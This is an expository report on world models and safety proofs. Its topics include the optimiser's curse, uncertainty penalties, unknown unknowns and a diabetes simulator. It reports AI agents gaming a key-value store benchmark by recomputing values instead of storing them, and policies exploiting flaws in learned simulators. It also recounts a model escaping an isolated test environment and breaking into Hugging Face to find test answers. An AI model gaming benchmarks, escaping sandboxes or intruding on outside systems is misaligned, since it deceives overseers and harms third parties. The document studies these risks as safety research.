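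A proof can cover such a hybrid if the explicit part limits what the neural part can do. Suppose a network estimates the cart's deceleration from a picture of the floor. If the world model allows every deceleration from 1 to 2 m/s² regardless of the estimate, the proof doesn't depend on the network, but the cart gains nothing from it. If the model allows only values within 0.2 m/s² of the estimate, the cart can drive faster on dry floors, but the proof then needs evidence that the network is never off by more than that.

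In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes measuring such errors continuously. The agent would learn an abstraction, a simplified model small enough for a verifier to check, and estimate how far its predictions differ from what really happens. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that has trained in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a promising shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. The verifier should therefore treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected data there.

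This is still a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that current error estimates often assume a fixed source of data. Those estimates describe the places the old controller visited, so they may not hold for a new controller that goes elsewhere. Delgrange also suggests a loop in which a language model writes world models as programs and a verifier returns counterexamples. The verifier can find a conflict between the program and the specification, but only new observations can reveal that a corridor in the real environment is blocked.

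### A small verified layer

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, which avoids verifying the large network by splitting a robot's controller in two. The large network turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A very small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines these numbers with readings from simple safety sensors and picks the action. For an indoor robot, the sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions.

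The safety rules have the form "if the sensors read this, never choose that action". The verifier looks for sensor readings at which the small network satisfies the rules whatever numbers the large network sends, so a misread image can't cause a violation there. In three simulated settings, it certified between 79% and 99% of the possible inputs. Outside the certified region, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The simulated robots violated the rules in up to 2.7% of runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield also lowered the success rate for three of the four controllers, by about two percentage points for two and by 12 points, from 80% to 68%, for the third.

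Corsi and colleagues then tested the system on a real robot. With the shield on, the robot had no collisions in 18 runs and reached its goal in 61% of them. With the shield off, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is good evidence that the shield works, but with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as about 15%.

In the simulations, the certificate only guaranteed, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. This is a share of all possible inputs, so a robot might spend much more than 0.5% of its time in the unsafe part. For the real robot, Corsi and colleagues lowered the confidence to 97.6% to keep the calculation manageable.

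The proof also contains hardly any world model. It shows which commands can follow from which sensor readings, and relies on the engineers' rules for what makes a command unsafe. Those rules assume that the sensors are accurate and detect every obstacle that matters, and that the robot has room to react. The method can't rule out hazards that can't be described in terms of the sensor readings. For example, Corsi and colleagues note that it can't yet enforce a rule against putting a glass down near the edge of a table.

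## What happens when a capable optimiser searches against the model?

Most of the tests described so far measure a model's average error over recorded or randomly chosen runs. An optimiser, such as a planner or a training algorithm, instead compares many plans in the model and keeps the one with the best score. A plan can get the best score because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the model's error on the chosen plan is what matters. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn that accurate predictions alone don't establish safety.

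### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 routes for the warehouse cart, all equally risky. The model's risk estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The planner picks the route with the lowest estimate, which is the one whose risk the model underestimates most. The largest of 1,000 such underestimates averages about 3.2, so the chosen route looks about 3.2 units safer than it is. A safety margin of three standard deviations would be enough for 99.9% of the routes, but it would fail for the chosen route about three times in four.

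Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and proved that it is general. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_b - v_b,$$

because $V_c \ge V_b$ and $v_c \le v_b$. If every estimate is right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so on average the chosen option can't turn out better than its estimate.

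The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. With three equally good options, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the original paper had 0.22). Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the model is wrong about every route by the same amount, choosing among them adds no further error.

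*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the choice itself may still be sound. Suppose the routes' true safety also varies, with a standard deviation of 1. The safest-looking of 1,000 routes then appears about 4.6 units safer than average and is really about 2.3 units safer. The planner has found a good route but overestimated its safety. That may not matter to someone who only wants a good route, but it does matter to someone who has to guarantee a level of risk.

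Smith and Winkler remove the bias by pulling each estimate towards a prior, in this case by half. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the prior is supposed to come from, which is a fair objection for rare accidents.

### Stronger search and heavier tails

How fast the curse grows with search depends on how often the model makes very large errors. The table gives the winning plan's average error, in standard deviations, when all plans are equally good. In the heavy-tailed column, the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$.

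| Plans compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

When a planner compares only ten plans, light-tailed and heavy-tailed model errors are hard to tell apart, so a model that looks fine with a weak planner can fail badly with a strong one. The errors of learned simulators are probably heavy-tailed, because a simulator can be nearly right in familiar conditions and very wrong in unfamiliar ones.

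*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about any measure that stands in for a goal. Maximising the measure does little harm if the gap between the measure and the goal is normally distributed, but it can be disastrous for the goal if the gap's distribution has thicker tails.

The outcome also depends on which plans the model is wrong about. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which the errors are normally distributed but affect only mediocre plans. The highest scores then go to mediocre plans with large errors, and the harder the optimiser searches, the closer its choice comes to an average plan.

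### Policies that exploited their simulators

In the best-known case, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 random plays of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a neural network on the recordings to simulate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulator. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which isn't possible in the real game.

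Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator was. At the lowest setting, the controller survived 2,086 time steps on average in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player making random moves (210). The simulated monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the controller did, so clever search contributed little to the simulator result. With much more randomness, the controller survived 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. The randomness helped because it made the tricks unreliable, but at a still higher setting, average survival in the real game dropped to 753 steps.

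Much larger simulators have the same problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters to simulate a humanoid robot lifting a box, starting from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot. In the simulator, the policy learned to move the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the box then teleported into its grasp. In another run, the box slid towards the hand from a distance.

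Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and retrained the simulator. After seven rounds and 4.4 more hours of recordings, a policy trained in the simulator lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. Even when the search stops finding exploits, a stronger search may still find more. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes the same failure in other robots, whose success rate rose in the model while it fell in reality.

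### The store that didn't store anything

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such stores from scratch and repeatedly improve them. A benchmark measured each store's speed and checked that each read returned the last value written.

After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became six times faster. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found that the store didn't save the values. The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed, so the program kept only a 16-byte seed per key and recomputed the value on every read. One of the paper's sample specifications has 250 million values of 100 bytes each and 8 gigabytes of memory. The values take up 25 gigabytes, but the seeds would take up only 4 and so fit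 in memory.

Real users store values that no program can recompute, so the store would have been useless to them. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the failure both to a missing requirement and to a model that didn't represent real data. A formal proof would not have caught it, because if every value comes from the benchmark's generator, the program provably always returns the last value written. Liu and colleagues recommend tests that restart the store and test values that include randomness the agent can't see.

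### What a sound proof changes

Ordinary tests leave some of the model's cases unchecked, and an optimiser can find a violation among them. If the proof system is sound, no plan with a valid proof violates the specification anywhere in the model, however hard the optimiser searches. If the model also allows everything the real system can do ($R \subseteq M$), the same is true in reality. The optimiser's curse then can't undermine the guarantee, because the guarantee holds for every plan with a valid proof, not just on average. This is probably the best argument for using proofs with strong optimisers.

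If $R \subseteq M$ fails somewhere, the search can still lead there. Suppose a strip of smooth paint covers 1% of the warehouse floor. The cart rolls faster on it but can decelerate at only 0.6 m/s², while the world model assumes at least 1 m/s². Every route across the strip still has a valid proof. A planner rewarded for quick trips learns to prefer the strip, even with no information about braking. The share of stops that violate the model might then rise from perhaps one in a hundred under the old controller to more than half under the new one.

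The earlier bound $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ therefore needs an $\varepsilon$ that holds for the plans the optimiser will choose, and conformance tests with the old controller don't provide one.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, are meant to keep a policy away from places where a learned model is unreliable. Both train several networks on the same data and use their predictions to estimate how uncertain the model is. MOPO replaces each step's reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends the run with a bad outcome when a step is very uncertain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits MOReL with strong guarantees about how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

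These methods work as long as $u$ is large wherever the error is large, which isn't always true. Amigo and colleagues compared two simulators of the humanoid. The spread of the predictions was about two-thirds of the actual error for the larger simulator and about a quarter for the smaller one, so a penalty based on the smaller one's spread would have been far too small. They call the smaller simulator "confidently wrong", and policies trained in simulators of that type failed all ten real attempts at each of three tasks.

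If a model underestimates the uncertainty of some plans, search makes the problem worse by favouring those plans. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score how far a simulated run can be trusted, and uses the score when training robots. But the score is also a learned prediction, so an optimiser can exploit its errors too.

### Staying close to what has been tried

Another defence is to penalise a new policy for differing from the old one, usually by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which is about models that score an AI's answers, shows that this doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the old policy makes some odd move once in a million decisions and the new one makes it once in a hundred, the divergence is only about 0.08. The gain in score can outweigh almost any penalty if the model's score for that move is far too high.

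A hard rule that allows only actions that appear many times in the records under similar conditions is safer, but the policy then can't improve much. In one of Amigo and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. A policy that imitated human demonstrations never got the cube fully in, while the policy trained in the simulator reached the goal in nine of ten runs.

### Searching less

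Comparing fewer plans only partly removes the optimiser's curse. With normal errors, cutting the number from a million to 1,000 removes a third of it. With heavy-tailed errors, the same cut removes about 90%, but the winning plan still looks 14 standard deviations better than it is.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a better way to limit search, called quantilisation. The system takes plans from a trusted source, such as the old controller, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. This makes any type of plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If one in 10,000 of the old controller's plans would cause an accident, choosing from the top 1% causes one at most 1% of the time. This bound holds whatever errors the model makes, but it is useful only if the source of plans is already very safe.

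Shorter plans also help, because errors have less time to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that, in worlds with finitely many states and actions where policies can vary continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. This definition counts even tiny reversals, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

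The same paper therefore also calculates a safe horizon. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance). Reversals in which model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than one full step's reward are impossible if the planner looks no further ahead than about

$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

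steps. For an error of 1% that is 11 steps, and for 0.01% it is 101. A model a hundred times as accurate thus allows only about nine times the horizon. The cart decides once a second, so even the better model would cover less than two minutes.

### Sets of models and independent checks

If a proof holds for every model in a set, an optimiser gains nothing by exploiting errors the set covers. But the set has to contain the truth for all plans at once, and error bars that hold with 95% confidence for each plan separately don't ensure this. With normal errors, covering 1,000 plans together at 95% confidence takes a margin of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and covering a million takes up to 5.3. Margins of this size are manageable, but the set gives no protection against an error that all its models share. For example, a proof over a thousand different workloads would still have accepted the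 key-value store if the same generator had produced the values in all of them.

Developers can also keep a second model away from the optimiser and use it only to check the final plan. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its estimate for the winning plan is right on average, however long the search was. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second model still overestimates the safety of the winner among the 1,000 routes by about 1.6 units. Krentsel and colleagues likewise recommend running final tests on inputs withheld during development.

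The check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers keep sending rejected plans back to the optimiser until one passes, the held-back model becomes part of the search, and they need a new one or measurements of the real system.

The last defence uses the optimiser to improve the model. The optimiser searches for the plan on which two rival models' predictions differ most, and engineers then find out which model is right, preferably through a cheap and safe experiment. Schwoebel and colleagues' agent did something similar on toy problems by choosing actions that would distinguish between candidate rules.

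Nobody seems to have tested this thoroughly on larger world models, but a related search works well on programs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, took 30 programs that AI had optimised for a benchmark and searched for inputs on which each did worse than the human-written original. They found 49 weaknesses. Most were large slowdowns, but seven were crashes or invalid results. When they fed such findings back into the optimisation, the final programs avoided the weaknesses, but the benchmark gains shrank, in some cases leaving the programs barely better than the human-written originals, evidently because some of the original gains had come from fitting the benchmark.

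For the cart, one model might assume grip is the same everywhere while another lets it vary with the surface. The search would then flag the painted strip, and engineers would test it with a brake tester before any planner had learned to prefer it. If neither model includes the paint, their predictions match for every route across the strip, so the search would not flag it.

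## What can be done about events the model does not contain?

A modeller can include an event without knowing its probability. If nobody knows how often the warehouse floor ices over, the model can allow ice at any time or give its probability a wide range. But the modeller can't do this for an event nobody has thought of, often called an unknown unknown. If nobody has thought of painted floors, a proof covers them only by luck. For example, the model might happen to allow any deceleration down to 0.5 m/s², which is low enough to cover painted floors too.

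### Why the list is never finished

The computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated the difficulty with a rowboat. You can use one to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and compatible. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. AI researchers call this the qualification problem. McCarthy proposed a logic in which a program assumes that things are as expected unless it has information to the contrary. That assumption is reasonable for planning a boat trip, but a safety proof that relies on it leaves out the unexpected events it should cover.

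Engineers face the same problem in probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways a plant's parts can fail and add up the probabilities of the combinations that cause an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in its guidance, about parameters (such as a pump's failure rate), about models, and about completeness. An NRC draft divides uncertainty about completeness into phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for handling.

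The total is therefore the probability of an accident from the listed causes only. If that probability is one in 100,000 per year and the listed causes account for a tenth of the real risk, the real probability is one in 10,000 per year. Analysts can't work out that fraction from the list, so they have to estimate it from the record of similar systems.

### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was designed for a tsunami, but a much smaller one than the one that hit it. *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Omoto, 2016) gives the design height as 3 metres in 1966 and 5.7 metres after a re-evaluation under a 2002 guide. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a 45-foot (14-metre) tsunami that hit the plant, according to the NRC's *Section 7. Fukushima Issues*.

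The hazard analysis had left out a large enough earthquake off that stretch of coast, though there was evidence that one could happen. A tsunami had flooded the plains around Sendai, farther north, in 869. A timeline published by the operator, TEPCO, includes a preliminary calculation and a draft paper on that tsunami, both from 2008. The International Atomic Energy Agency later found that an analysis from 2007 to 2009 had assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake and a tsunami of about 15 metres, according to a Kyodo story republished by ICSF, a fishworkers' organisation. The agency criticised TEPCO for not acting on the warnings, International Business Times reported.

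The plant's defences were also based on an underestimate of the damage a flood can do. Once water gets into a room, all the equipment in it can fail at once rather than gradually as the water rises, and at Fukushima several reactors were in trouble at the same time.

So people knew such an event could happen, even though the plant's safety case did not include it. Many so-called unknown unknowns are probably like this, so asking outsiders and acting on their answers is one of the cheapest remedies. Another remedy is to plan for consequences instead of causes. Since 2019, US rules have required nuclear plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis, including a loss of all alternating-current power. A plan that starts from the loss of power can also work for floods and storms that nobody has listed. For the cart, a plan for brakes that work half as well as expected covers paint, oil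 and some kinds of ice.

### What counting can show

Statistics can put an upper bound on the risk from unlisted events without naming them. The bound from conformance testing, which statisticians call the rule of three, says with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$ after $n$ independent trials without a failure. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion such trials. If each trial is an hour of driving, one cart running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 carts would need 34. The oldest reactor at Fukushima had run for 40 years by 2011, but 40 years without a disastrous tsunami show only that the yearly chance of one is below about 7%.

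The Good-Turing estimate measures how much is still missing from a list. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If $N_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once in $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

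If the cart's log contains 10,000 objects found in its path, and 40 types, such as a balloon and a dropped glove, appear only once, the next object has about a 0.4% chance of being a type not in the log. This is because an entry picked at random from the log has exactly a 40 in 10,000 chance of being the only one of its type. The next object should be about as likely to differ in type from every logged object as that entry is to differ from the other 9,999.

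A similar formula covers rarely seen types. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the total probability of all types seen exactly $k$ times as $(k+1)N_{k+1}/n$. If 15 types appear twice in the log, the next object has a 0.3% chance of belonging to a type seen only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses this idea to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions for which it has too few examples. By this estimate, 0.7% of the objects the cart meets would belong to types it has seen at most once.

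The estimate depends on how someone sorts the logged objects into types. The share that counts as new ranges from almost all, if every glove is a new type, to none, if every object is an "obstacle". The estimate also doesn't predict whether the next new object will be a balloon or a forklift.

Both methods also assume that the future resembles the past. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the estimate with coloured balls drawn from an urn and put back each time, so the contents never change. The assumption fails if the cart moves to a garden centre, or if a new controller takes it down aisles the old one avoided, because the probabilities of what it encounters change.

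### Searching for hazards on the road

Carmakers have a standard for finding unlisted hazards, ISO 21448. It covers dangers that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera fails to distinguish a pale lorry from the sky. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the procedure. Developers identify potentially hazardous scenarios and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. They test the known scenarios, then have to show that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable too. After release, they monitor the cars on the road, partly to check their estimate of the remaining risk.

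Testers look for unknown scenarios by driving long distances in ordinary traffic and by running simulations that vary the weather, road layout and other drivers' behaviour. Simulation is far cheaper than driving, but it can only combine elements that someone has put into it.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), one common criterion is that the remaining risk should be no greater than with a competent human driver. American drivers have a fatal crash roughly once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse. A major software change would weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

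This approach is weaker than a proof because it allows for some hazardous scenarios to remain, but it is more realistic to give those scenarios a share of the total risk than to treat everything outside the model as impossible, as a proof does.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

A machine can act cautiously around a danger nobody listed if it can detect when its surroundings are unfamiliar, an ability researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The detector learns only from familiar data, and must then accept familiar inputs and flag the rest.

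Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect every kind of novelty. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel inputs. If a puddle and a patch of polished dry concrete sometimes produce identical pictures, whether the detector should flag such a picture depends on how common puddles are, and that can't be learned from pictures of dry floors. Even without overlap, the task is impossible for many classes of detectors. Ordinary fully connected networks can then learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many pictures, but the number is so vast that the result gives little assurance in practice.

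Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection can be learned, for example when the novel images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They concluded that different settings need different detectors. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUC, a common score that gives the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random novel one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learning, which turns several, but not all, of the negative results into positive ones.

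Test results show a similar pattern. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, leading detectors for a large image classifier had an AUC of about 95% when the novel images were clearly different from the familiar ones, but just under 80% when they resembled them.

Even a good novelty detector is awkward to use when novel objects are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of novel objects and raises a false alarm for 5% of familiar ones. Among 10,000 objects, 40 of them novel, it catches 38, misses two, and raises 498 false alarms. About 93% of its alarms are then false, and people who get that many false alarms tend to stop responding. A runtime monitor like ModelPlex doesn't have to identify novel objects, but it detects the paint only after the cart has started sliding.

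### When stopping isn't safe

An alarm is useful only if the machine then has something safe to do. Developers of self-driving cars call the safe state a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping at the side of the road. Pulling over can itself cause harm in a situation nobody planned for. In October 2023, a car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision and made the robotaxi pull over, which dragged the pedestrian about six metres.

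Some machines can't be made safe just by shutting them down. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel, at about 6% of full power initially and around 1% several hours later. The tsunami had knocked out most of the power needed to cool it. An aircraft in flight and a patient's ventilator can't safely stop either.

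Engineers then need a backup that can keep working, preferably with its own sensors and power supply. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes one such design for cars, the Safety Shell, which uses several channels so that the car doesn't depend on just one. Planners can also keep a safe state within reach. For example, twin-engine airliners that cross oceans must stay within a set flying time of an airport where they can land. A proof can include a limit like that, but only for problems that leave the aircraft able to fly.

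### An agent that asks for help

An AI agent could also leave unfamiliar actions to someone it trusts. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that does this and proved a guarantee about events its designers never described.

The agent has a large collection of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, say 99%. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case value across the selected models. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, a trusted mentor chooses the action instead. The mentor also chooses at times when the agent estimates that the mentor would do much better.

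Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as the cart crossing red paint at full speed. Among the agent's models is a gloomy copy of the true one, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as $E$ has not happened, the data can't favour either model over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the gloomy copy stays in the set. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers to the mentor. With $w$ as the initial probability of the true model, the chance that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

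$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

If $c_E$ and $w$ are both 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that together hold all but a hundred-millionth of the total probability. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help.

The guarantee assumes that the true world is among the models, and the section on misspecified inference showed how much this matters. Including every computable model makes the assumption plausible but makes the probabilities impossible to calculate. The collection must also contain the gloomy copy, so a program must be able to recognise $E$ within the models' limits on time and memory. True rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor must not cause the disaster. The guarantee also covers only what the agent does. If a tsunami is coming whatever the agent chooses, the agent can only hand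 over control.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar result with a simpler design. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers rewards as low as $-L$ possible. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to $-1$ or below, and also at random times that become rarer. If the shortest program that recognises $E$ has $K$ bits, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does, provided that

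$$L \ge 2^{K+C},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, and with it the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $2^K$ alone is about $10^{30}$. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly and that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which the mentor might be unable to stop.

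*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can safely ask less and less over time only if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to learners that must also earn high rewards. The guarantee assumes that what is right in one situation is usually right in similar ones. Its limit on the average shortfall in reward shrinks slowly. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps if one number describes the situation, and about four million times as many if ten numbers are needed. The assumption is also weakest where small changes matter most. For example, floors at 1°C and −1°C have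 similar temperatures, but only the colder one is icy.

### Are proofs pointless in an open world?

Sceptics argue that a proof is of little use when its list of events can never be complete, because lowering the proved risk achieves little once unlisted causes dominate. How far this applies depends on the share of accidents that come from listed causes. A proof that rules out every listed cause cuts the risk tenfold if those causes account for 90% of accidents, but only by a tenth if they account for 10%. A proof would therefore help much more with carts that run into walls mostly because they brake too late than with a machine whose accidents are nearly all one-off surprises.

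Others conclude that engineers should make the world less open, as with the cart's fenced track. Railways do this on a large scale, with fences and signals that keep trains apart. This seems the better response wherever a fence is practical, but a capable AI may find a way through it. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, in which an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with program packages, and reached the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Blocking outgoing connections and keeping real passwords out of reach would have contained the model.

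Developers can't fence off public roads and coastlines from everything the model leaves out, but they can at least report the proved and unproved parts of the risk separately. For the cart, they might state that no listed cause can make it hit a wall. They might add that, based on 30,000 stops without a collision, the risk from all other causes is below one in 10,000 per stop as long as the warehouse stays the same.

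## Can living systems be modelled well enough?

The best evidence that living systems can be modelled well enough comes from type 1 diabetes. People with it produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take up glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages blood vessels over the years. Too much can push glucose below about 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) and leave the brain short of fuel, because it stores only a few minutes' supply. An artificial pancreas automates the injections. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm chooses the dose, and a pump delivers it.

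*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, for testing such algorithms. In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator in place of animal trials. Three months later the FDA approved a human trial of a controller based on simulations alone.

### Three hundred virtual patients

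The simulator divides the body's glucose into an amount $G_p$ in the blood and fast-mixing tissues, and an amount $G_t$ in slower tissues such as muscle. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, give the equations:

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1G_p + k_2G_t, \qquad \frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1G_p - k_2G_t.$$

After a meal, the liver adds glucose at the rate $EGP$ and the gut at the rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys remove $E$ when the glucose level is very high. The terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe exchange between the two compartments. Insulin lowers $EGP$ and raises $U_{id}$, the amount that muscle and fat take up. Both effects lag behind the injection, because insulin has to travel from under the skin into the blood and then act. A controller that responds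 only to the present reading can therefore give too much insulin after a meal and cause low glucose hours later. Kovatchev and colleagues saw this in the simulator with one standard type of controller, and doctors had seen it in patients.

A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 free parameters. The researchers drew the simulator's 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children at random from a joint distribution of these parameters. For the first version, they had reliable distributions only for people without diabetes, so they kept the variation between those people and shifted some of the averages, for example by assuming that the liver produces more glucose in diabetes. Separate models simulate the sensor's errors and the pump's delays.

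Kovatchev and colleagues checked that the virtual patients showed the same range of responses to insulin as real patients and reproduced glucose records from several clinical studies. They still said that simulation must come before clinical trials but could not replace them. In the human trials that followed, automatic control cut overnight episodes of low glucose from 23 to 5.

### The low readings that the simulator missed

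Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, ran a stricter test with 96 after-meal glucose records from 24 patients. For each record, Visentin gave the same meal and insulin to all 100 virtual adults and picked the one whose glucose curve came closest. This tests whether the model contains a virtual adult who behaves like the real patient, which is close to the condition $R \subseteq M$ that a safety proof needs.

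At normal and high glucose, the 2008 version passed easily. At low glucose, the best matches were accurate, or wrong in a harmless way, for only 41% of readings. The patients had 37 episodes of low glucose and their virtual counterparts had 19. So the version the FDA accepted understated the risk by missing about half of the events that matter most for safety.

One reason was that the model left out the way insulin becomes more effective once glucose falls below a certain level, which drives glucose down further. Dalla Man and colleagues added this effect in 2013, along with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In the new version, the virtual patients had 32 low episodes, and 86% of the low readings passed. They also spent more time at low glucose than the real patients, 6.2% against 4.0%, so that error is now on the cautious side.

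The FDA had accepted both versions of the simulator only for a single meal. A virtual patient who ate the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner would have responded the same way each time, unlike a real patient. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2017 version added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day. Exercise also changes how much insulin a person needs, but the simulator doesn't include it, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*.

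### What regulators ask for

Regulators have since become more willing to accept computer models, as *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. A 2022 US law removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials and allowed computer models as an alternative. FDA guidance followed in 2023. In January 2026 an international body that includes the US and European regulators adopted ICH M15, the first shared guideline on using models in drug development. The FDA guidance and ICH M15 both take the risk-based approach of ASME's V&V 40 and require developers to define what the model is for.

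Practice lags behind the new guidelines. For each of five organ systems, Balmus and colleagues picked the line of work that came closest to what ICH M15 expects, and four of the five had not defined the model's intended use. They also point out that simulated trials leave out missed doses, dosing errors and other medicines. They call the guidelines largely untested on models that span cells, tissues and organs.

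### From one bacterium to a minimal cell

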